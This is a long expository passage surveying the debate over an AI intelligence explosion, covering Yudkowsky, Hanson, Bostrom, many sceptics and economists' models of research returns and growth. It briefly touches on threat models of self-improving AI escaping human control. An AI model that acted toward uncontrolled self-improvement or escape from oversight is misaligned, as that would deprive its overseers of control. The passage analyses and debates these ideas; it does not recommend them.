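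If self-improvement has a factor below 1, it fizzles out. With a factor slightly above 1, it resembles the world economy, which has long grown exponentially without exploding. Yudkowsky expected a factor well above 1 and very short rounds. The length of a round matters a great deal. A program that gets 0.1% better every hour improves more than 6,000-fold in a year, while a chip factory with a hundredfold return takes the whole year to produce it.

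His main evidence was human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million years, less than the 3.2 million he gives for the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better wiring had let our ancestors think as well with fewer neurons, and extra thinking had been of little use, their brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more useful.

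A sceptic could argue that selection for intelligence may have been much stronger in the later period. Yudkowsky accepted that it probably was, but he thought the mathematics of natural selection limited how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 768 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits usually disappear, so if returns had fallen steeply, evolution would have nearly stopped.

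Another possibility is that people outperform chimpanzees mainly because they can talk, write and accumulate knowledge. That would be a one-time gain, which a machine could not repeat by becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that such one-time gains exist but doubted that they are all in the past. For example, programs can copy skills directly to one another, which people cannot do.

Yudkowsky found evidence in both directions in chess. With a fixed program, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points, so the returns on hardware diminish. But better methods could more than make up for weaker hardware. Deep Rybka 3, a commercial program, was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power by his figures. A lead that large corresponds to scoring about 95% of the available points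 in a match.

Yudkowsky also used Kasparov as an example of how badly human minds combine. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, advised by strong young players, and won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky thought this suggested that one well-integrated machine might outperform a much larger number of human researchers. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the example.

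Returns to research were mixed. Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, but computing power had grown faster. Returns to science as a whole looked much worse, because productivity growth in the United States had fallen since the 1970s even though the number of papers doubled about every 27 years. Yudkowsky mostly blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human communication, which machines would not share. He may have been right, but he had much less evidence for this explanation than for the slowdown, and an economist could just as easily conclude that ideas were getting harder to find.

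Yudkowsky acknowledged gaps in his argument. The evidence from brains shows that returns did not collapse, but gives almost no indication of their size. His paper leaves building a finished model as an open problem. He did not know how capable a program must be to set off the process, and guessed only that the threshold lay far above today's automatic code optimisers and below a very fast machine version of von Neumann. The stage before superintelligence might last years or seconds. He also accepted that a fast mind may have to wait for slow experiments, although he thought a machine would find ways round most such delays.

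Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to learn to predict the shapes of proteins, then use custom-made proteins to build molecular factories and far better computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that could not redesign itself, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, but no molecular factories followed. This was only a partial test of his scenario, because he had in mind a general intelligence that could also decide what to build. Still, the step from protein prediction to rapid construction was clearly longer than his scenario allowed.

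### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky had worked out many of these ideas in an argument with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thousands of people followed the argument. Both men expected AI to transform the world, and Hanson's growth models had the economy doubling within months. They disagreed about whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else, a possibility they nicknamed "foom".

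In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help make better tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good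 tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count as a precedent. Better software helped Engelbart's team a little but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would use that better thinking to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky preferred the precedent of humans, whose abilities far surpassed those of other apes. Hanson answered that he could not see why AIs would have a larger cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

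Much of the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about which evidence to trust. Hanson distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases. He preferred to start from earlier jumps in growth, such as those brought by farming and industry, and to assume that the next would resemble them. Yudkowsky thought past growth rates depended on human brains staying the same, so nobody should expect them to hold once minds began to change. He compared that expectation to the mistake of policymakers who relied on an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which shifted when they tried to exploit it. He also complained that everybody who reasoned from precedent picked a different one. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and some sceptics chose failed prophecies of a new world.

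The debate was most useful in clarifying what would decide it. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, including designs that depend on a few crucial choices and information that rivals cannot copy. He argued that farming and industry produced smaller gaps than the rise of humans did, mainly because knowledge had become easier to copy. Yudkowsky agreed that copying narrows gaps. Chimpanzees could not catch up with humans because human genes never spread to them, while China could grow faster than Australia by importing existing technology. By 2013 the success of open-source chess programs had moved him somewhat closer to Hanson's view, though he still expected one project to win.

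Since then several AI companies have stayed close to one another in progress, and methods have spread between them through engineers, published papers and public models. This favours Hanson so far, but it does not settle the question, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about the period after machines take over the research.

### From mailing lists to companies

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (Haggstrom, 2013). It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its most important early donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, who offered $100,000 in matching funds in 2006. That May, the institute helped organise the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with Kurzweil as the main speaker. The Summits became annual events where believers met investors, scientists and critics.

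Kurzweil's version spread more through business. In 2009 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with support from Google. It ran short courses for executives and entrepreneurs on exponentially improving technologies, but was never an accredited university. It drew much more on Kurzweil's trends than on Yudkowsky's warnings.

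Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, at a time when most researchers avoided the subject. After reading Ray Kurzweil, Legg had made his own forecast that human-level AI would arrive around 2028. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit and used the trip to approach Peter Thiel, whose venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Other investors included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute.

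Other start-ups had similar aims. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat names Numenta, which the inventor of the PalmPilot founded, and Vicarious, which promised software that "thinks and learns like a human". Vicarious raised $40 million in March 2014 from investors including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Google went furthest, hiring Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language. In 2013 Yudkowsky noted that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had publicly expressed interest in "real AI", but said that, as far as he knew, the company was only paying for speculative research. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. The purchase shows that Google valued general AI research and the people doing it, but not that its managers expected an intelligence explosion.

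Bostrom, by then a professor at Oxford, gave the argument its most respectable form in *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014. He wrote the speed of the process as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so effort rises with intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which corresponds to a power of 1 in the standard equation. A power above 1 requires recalcitrance to fall as the system improves, or effort to rise faster than intelligence. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence,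 it cancels out the added effort and intelligence grows at a steady rate.

The formula restates Good's missing premise without supplying any measurements. Bostrom argued instead from hypothetical cases, such as a machine quickly absorbing the contents of the internet or spreading to a large stock of existing computers. He concluded that a takeoff lasting decades was unlikely and that one lasting minutes to a few years was more plausible. Most of the book covers what goals the machine might have and how people might control it, and this part alarmed executives.

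On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended it the following year.

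## Why most computer scientists and executives rejected it

Unlike Musk, Gates and Altman, most leading computer scientists and technology executives who commented on an intelligence explosion before 2014 thought it unlikely, or too remote to be worth their time. The best records of their views are a magazine issue from June 2008 and an expert panel's report from August 2009. Both contain more opinions than arguments, and most of the detailed objections came later.

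### The 2008 singularity issue

*The Singularity* (2008) was a special issue of IEEE Spectrum, the members' magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The editors commissioned articles mainly from people who had not taken a public position, and placed Vinge's contribution last.

Glenn Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the opening essay in IEEE Spectrum, correctly describes Good's process, in which machines design smarter machines in weeks or days. But most of the essay attacks a different belief, that people alive today will escape death by uploading their minds to computers. Zorpette notes that the predicted dates fall conveniently within the believers' own lifetimes. The science writer John Horgan goes further and calls the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" (quoted in Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity*, 2008). The philosopher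 Alfred Nordmann attacks the extrapolation of exponential trends, and the subtitle of his *Singular Simplicity* (2008) calls the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

The comparison with religion may explain why some people found the idea attractive, but it is not evidence about whether machines can improve themselves. Good's argument does not involve uploading or immortality. Zorpette took consciousness to be central to every version of the singularity, and much of the issue is about it, but Good's argument does not require it. A machine that designs better machines would start the process whether or not it was conscious.

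The magazine also asked ten well-known people for their views.

| Respondent | View of a singularity | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time | Human ability depends on hands and bodies as well as intellect |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm and Numenta | Runaway growth will never happen | Intelligence comes largely from experience, and exponential growth exhausts resources |
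| T. J. Rodgers, head of Cypress Semiconductor | Does not believe in it | We would have seen one by now |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | No reason to believe in it | Many imagined futures, such as domed cities, never arrived |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Possible, but probably not for centuries | Life and intelligence are more complex than believers think |
| Gordon Bell, Microsoft researcher | Basically supports the idea | Has trouble seeing the specific steps |
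| John Casti, systems researcher | Sound, with only the timing in doubt | None |
| Jim Fruchterman, social entrepreneur | Plausible as a major change of pace | None |
| Eric Hahn, investor | No clear verdict | Improving human health and education would achieve more |
| Esther Dyson, investor | Interested in one that comes from biology | None |

Five of the ten were doubtful or hostile and three were sympathetic, so even this group was less united than the issue's tone suggests. Only Hawkins directly addressed the feedback loop. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, possibly quickly, but did not expect runaway improvement. Moore admitted he did not know why he was a sceptic. The following year, according to HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009), Intel's chief technology officer was more open to the idea and thought machines could ultimately match human intelligence.

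IEEE Spectrum's two-page chart *Who's who in the singularity* (2008) sorted prominent people by how strongly they believed in it. Bostrom complained that the chart's colour code marked him as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. The same chart correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

Three contributors described abilities that machines still lacked, and these claims are the easiest to check. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description. They wrote that no program came close to passing. Chatbots now do this routinely, though few people would accept it as proof of consciousness. The roboticist Rodney Brooks listed the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old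 and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. Machines have since improved enormously at language and object recognition, but much more slowly at dexterity. Brooks expected the singularity to be "a period, not an event", and nothing since has contradicted that.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering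 in 1975.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. That statement includes no vote, probability or date. The report describes an intelligence explosion as computers one day designing computers more intelligent than themselves, without specifying how fast this would happen or whether it would continue.

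The group that studied these questions wanted AI scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes had a "low likelihood" and to explain why they felt comfortable, but the report does not give their reasons. The group proposed this reassurance even though some of its members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to estimate how likely one was.

The report comes closest to giving a reason when it compares AI with biology in 1975. Biologists had then suddenly gained the power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing.

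About five years later, Selman described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*. The main cause was that machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of failure. They did so using neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman wrote that nobody had predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

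Selman still listed common-sense reasoning as an important unknown. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader has to work out that "it" refers to the table. Language models now handle such sentences easily, so the slow progress that had reassured the panel turned out to be temporary. Faster progress made it more believable that people can build an ultraintelligent machine, which was Good's first premise, but it did not show that such a machine could keep improving itself at an increasing rate.

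### Failed forecasts and professional caution

AI researchers had good reason to be careful about bold predictions. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy planned to spend about a year and about $100,000 building a "thinking machine" based on Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks (Markoff 2016). Around the same time Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years.

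Disappointment with AI led to funding cuts and business failures. The British government cut AI funding after a scathing 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and American funders cut theirs in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. In robotics, "scores of start-up companies" went out of business, according to the Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*. Anyone who had lost a grant or a job this way would have been reluctant to promise an intelligence explosion.

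This record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but it is weaker evidence against the mechanism. A computer did eventually win at chess, as Simon predicted, though later than he expected.

Taking the subject seriously could also make a researcher look foolish. AAAI's description of the panel's task referred to the "myths and potential realities" of public anxiety about AI. In *The Singularity will go mainstream*, Wood (2008) predicted that people would soon be unable to dismiss the idea as "freaky or outlandish", and that a long-term business plan that ignored it would look incompetent. Anthropic's prospectus discussed the idea 18 years later.

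Other sceptics thought the subject was premature. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a mild version of this view in *The Singularity Is Far*. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, but thought no one knew enough to say much worthwhile about it. He later took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, was blunter. In March 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's argument about research priorities depended on human-level AI being far away, and experts disagreed widely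 about that. When IEEE Spectrum asked a new group in 2017 when computers would become as capable as human brains, the answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder 2017).

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, objected in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) to the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with mice below people and machines climbing past both. He argued that minds combine many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly therefore thought "smarter than humans" had no clear meaning. He also doubted that any of these abilities could grow without limit, and criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that thought alone can solve problems that require experiments.

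The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, made a more detailed case in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain is adapted to a particular body and environment, and asked whether a human brain placed in an octopus would survive for more than a few days. He also argued that circumstances matter as well as brains, since most people with exceptionally high IQs never do exceptional work, and a child who grew up without human company would not invent mathematics.

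Chollet's best objection is to the third step of Good's argument, in which a machine that surpasses any person improves on a design that people produced. Millions of people contribute to the design of an advanced computer or AI system over generations, using tools and knowledge that others left them. A machine could be more capable than any individual and still be much less productive than this community.

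Defenders of the argument have a good answer, which is to run many machines. Solomonoff meant his ten thousand copies to match a community, and each copy could use the same books, software and scientific papers as people. Yudkowsky also replied to Chollet in 2017 that human brains evolved on the savannah yet designed spacecraft, so a mind can be useful far outside the environment that shaped it.

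Kelly's objection has a different weakness, which is that an explosion requires only a machine that is good at AI research, not one that beats people and animals at everything. The philosopher David Chalmers noted that his version of the argument would work just as well with another capacity in place of intelligence, as long as machines could use that capacity to increase the capacity itself.

Later results weakened the claim that machines can only have narrow skills. In 2019 Chollet published a set of visual puzzles that test how efficiently a system learns something new. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, scored about 5% on them in 2024, and the company's o3 scored between 76% and 88% that December, depending on how much computing power it used. But a machine that produces a new training method still has to run experiments to test whether it works.

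### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level AI also needs software based on a scientific understanding of the mind. Such understanding becomes harder to extend as it grows, because each discovery about a complex natural system reveals detail that requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake and thought it made a singularity by 2045 very unlikely.

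Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain could not be as complicated as they supposed, because the genome contains its design. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and roughly half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. As an example of rapid progress in software, he said that the time computers needed to solve one production-planning problem fell by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

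One planning problem is a small sample. A short set of instructions can also produce something that takes centuries to understand. Neither side anticipated how little understanding engineers would need to build capable systems. Engineers train language models on huge amounts of text, and the models acquire abilities that nobody wrote into them or can fully explain. This undermines Horgan's argument from the mysteries of the brain, as well as the complexity brake as a reason to expect no human-level AI.

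The brake could still slow the later stages. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* applies it to AI companies. It accepts that models are getting much better at every narrow task in building a leading model, but argues that friction increases as companies add computing power and AI agents, with more of the work lost or repeated. The title refers to a loop that keeps running but loses something on each round.

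### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, accepted for the sake of argument that machines would design machines, and asked how much better each would be at designing than the last. In January 2018 he used chess as an analogy in a piece for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. A chess player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. Over more than thirty years, the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line, while computing power and the quality of algorithms grew exponentially.

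Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a program's rating. The program then needs four times the computing power to gain 100 points, and another fourfold increase to gain the next 100. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles twenty times in thirty years. It grows about a millionfold, while the rating rises by 1,000 points.

Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like this. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of ability:

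$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k \log A$$

Suppose a machine with an ability of 2 improves at first by one unit a year and takes 16 months to reach 4. A machine with an ability of 512 improves only nine times as fast, so it takes about 54 years to reach 1,024. In the standard equation, this corresponds to a power that keeps falling towards zero. Ability keeps growing, but there is no explosion.

The argument's weak point is its choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and the 1,000 points in the example multiply them by more than 300. The same data would therefore show exponential growth if chess ability were measured by the odds of winning. Neither scale shows how much faster a better machine would design its successor. Felten acknowledged that nobody knew whether machine design resembles chess, but he found it very plausible from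 his knowledge of complexity theory, which studies how much more computers can achieve with more resources. He argued that this was enough to refute Good's word "unquestionably", and that believers in an intelligence explosion had the burden of proof.

Language models are a more recent example of how returns can diminish sharply on one measure while the results become much more useful. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that ten times as much computing power reduced a model's error in predicting text by only about 11%. Yet these small reductions took models from writing passable paragraphs to writing working software.

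### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The most systematic sceptical paper is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2024). He accepts that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the hypothesis that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence.

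Thorstad's main evidence is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. In semiconductors, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

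But the semiconductor figures are less discouraging than they look. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If chips had done the research, they would have kept pace as long as having three million times as many transistors let them do eighteen times as much of it. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if research difficulty grows at least as fast as research capacity.

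Thorstad answers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. He cites research that found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling as in chess. This is his strongest argument, but its conclusion, like Felten's, depends on how one measures ability.

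He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster but the last tenth cannot, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. New factories, power stations and mines take time to build, and designers cannot shrink transistors much further because they are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such a limit rules out a strict explosion. It is much less reassuring about the policy version, since research at ten times today's speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

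All growth eventually stops. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model in which world population, now about 8 billion, would become infinite by 2026. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a similar point about smartphones, whose sales soared from 2010 until the market was saturated around 2015. But neither example shows where the limit for AI lies, and smartphones had already reached a large share of humanity when sales levelled off.

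Thorstad is most convincing when he examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers claimed that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He offered Turing as evidence, since Turing was only somewhat more capable than the average person but helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Many people at least as intelligent as Turing designed nothing comparable.

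Bostrom had suggested that AI might get easier to improve as it became more capable, in which case the standard equation has a power of 2. He supported this with Moore's law, imagining a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort behind Moore's law had risen eighteen-fold. The history of chips therefore does not support Bostrom's model, though the model may still be right about AI.

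Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion from newer data. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns, and its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* judges that progress driven by software alone is "more likely to accelerate than not". The dispute is now about measurement, so a philosophical argument about the burden of proof cannot settle it.

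### Sceptics who accept rapid progress

By 2025 few serious sceptics still claimed that AI was making little progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. Adoption takes time because companies have to reorganise their work and learn what they can trust AI to do, and in areas such as medicine they have to prove that a system is safe. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

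This is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of society. It applies less well to AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. The model still has to be reliable enough to save researchers more time than they spend checking its work.

In September 2026, Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster who is usually optimistic about new technology, made the most direct recent case against an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, that it has superhuman abilities in some narrow areas, and that it will keep advancing faster than almost any other technology. But he calculates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop works like Yudkowsky's chain reaction, where the threshold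 is 1, its current strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. The further improvements that follow from an initial one would then add at most a quarter of the original gain before the process died out.

Naam's estimate depends on the data and on his model, and he said better data were needed. He also pointed out that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, was agnostic about an explosion and unsure how much it mattered in practice. He expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one.

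## Why most economists expected ordinary growth

Most economists doubted that self-improving machines would change economic growth much, though they seldom argued that such machines were impossible. Their reason was that no earlier invention had changed growth for long. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, and it is now more than 20 times as high as in 1870.

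Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s. Engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet followed, and many of these inventions also took over part of research. Yet apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in an article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). His most striking example is computing, where an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Anyone who had foreseen this in 1970 could reasonably have expected most workers to become obsolete.

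In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford business graduates, Jones (2026) offered a pessimistic reading of this record, in which growth would have slowed without a steady supply of great inventions and AI is merely the next one needed to keep it at 2%. He thought this possible but expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

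The steady 2% growth rate comes from one country in one period. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu disagreed about how much weight it deserves. Besiroglu pointed out that growth had sped up after the arrival of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that several East Asian economies had grown by more than 10% a year. Clancy replied that none of those accelerations came from a sudden influx of intelligence, and that the Asian economies were catching up with richer ones. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that AI able to do most or all human work would bring at least a decade of growth at ten times the past rate, and Clancy gave 10% to 20%.

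### Why research effort has to keep rising

The eighteen-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which became economists' standard evidence for diminishing returns to research. Bloom and colleagues published the final version in the American Economic Review in 2020. They measure the productivity of research as

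$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as anything that raises output or performance by a fixed percentage. It counts researchers across the whole economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of skilled people that the money could have hired.

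For computer chips, the growth rate barely moved while the number of researchers kept rising, so research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

Research effort across the whole American economy has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 or 14 years to keep growth steady.

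The figures for the whole economy include new technologies, so they show that research productivity fell even as people kept inventing replacements for technologies with diminishing returns, as electricity followed steam. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop yields, in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the companies they examined.

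If this pattern continues, a one-time doubling of the research workforce raises growth for a while, and then the boost fades as ideas become harder to find. AI that only assists researchers might have the same effect. But the data come from a period when people did the research and nobody could copy a researcher. The data also don't show that ideas become harder to find at a fixed rate regardless of what people do. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so quickly because companies expanded their research so quickly.

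### Weak links

Economists' other main reason for caution is that one weak part can limit production as a whole. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold, and no improvement to the rest of the shuttle would have saved it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this principle.

Suppose that a tenth of the economy's tasks, measured by cost, cannot be sped up. AI multiplies productivity in all the others by *A*, and each task keeps the workers and machines it has today. If output is the weighted harmonic mean of productivity in the two groups, then relative to today

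$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.9}{A} + \dfrac{0.1}{1}}$$

| Productivity in nine-tenths of tasks | Total output |
|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.8 times today's |
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| Infinite | 10 times |

Going from a hundredfold improvement to an infinite one adds less than a tenth to output, because by then the tasks that have not improved impose almost all of the limit on output.

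The limit of ten depends on how easily the economy can use more of one task to make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If *s* is the share of costs that goes to the tasks with infinite productivity, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

This formula comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026). The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity in nine-tenths of tasks raises output only 2.7-fold. At 0.75 it raises output a thousandfold, and at 1 or above the increase has no limit. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about the value of σ, which nobody can measure well for tasks that AI has not yet taken over. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) likewise attributes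 the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously they take weak links.

The formula also assumes that workers whose tasks are automated do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tenth of tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, ten times as much of that work would get done. With σ at 0.5, output would then rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

A more general reply to the argument from weak links is that they limit how high output can go but need not prevent a period of fast growth on the way there. A tenfold rise in output means growth of 16.6% a year if it takes 15 years, far outside American experience, but only 4.7% a year if it takes 50. Besiroglu made this reply to Clancy, arguing that output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated, because companies can add computing power much faster than a population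 can grow.

Clancy answered that people could also have built as many cranes, industrial robots and calculators as they wanted, and the workers these machines replaced did move to other jobs, yet growth stayed the same. He explained why with a simplified version of a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In this version, invention requires many tasks, machines take over 1% of them each year, and the displaced workers retrain for the rest, so each remaining task gets 1% more workers a year. If ideas also become harder to find, so that each task needs 1% more hours a year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%.

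In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or eventually covers every task. Besiroglu thought automation would become much faster because a single AI system might take over many tasks at once. Earlier machines each took over a narrow piece of work and required expensive changes to everything around it.

### How slowly an explosion could arrive

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the speed of automation from historical data. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so their measurement, which they call "heroic", relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The tool listed 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far each one was automated between 1920 and 2020.

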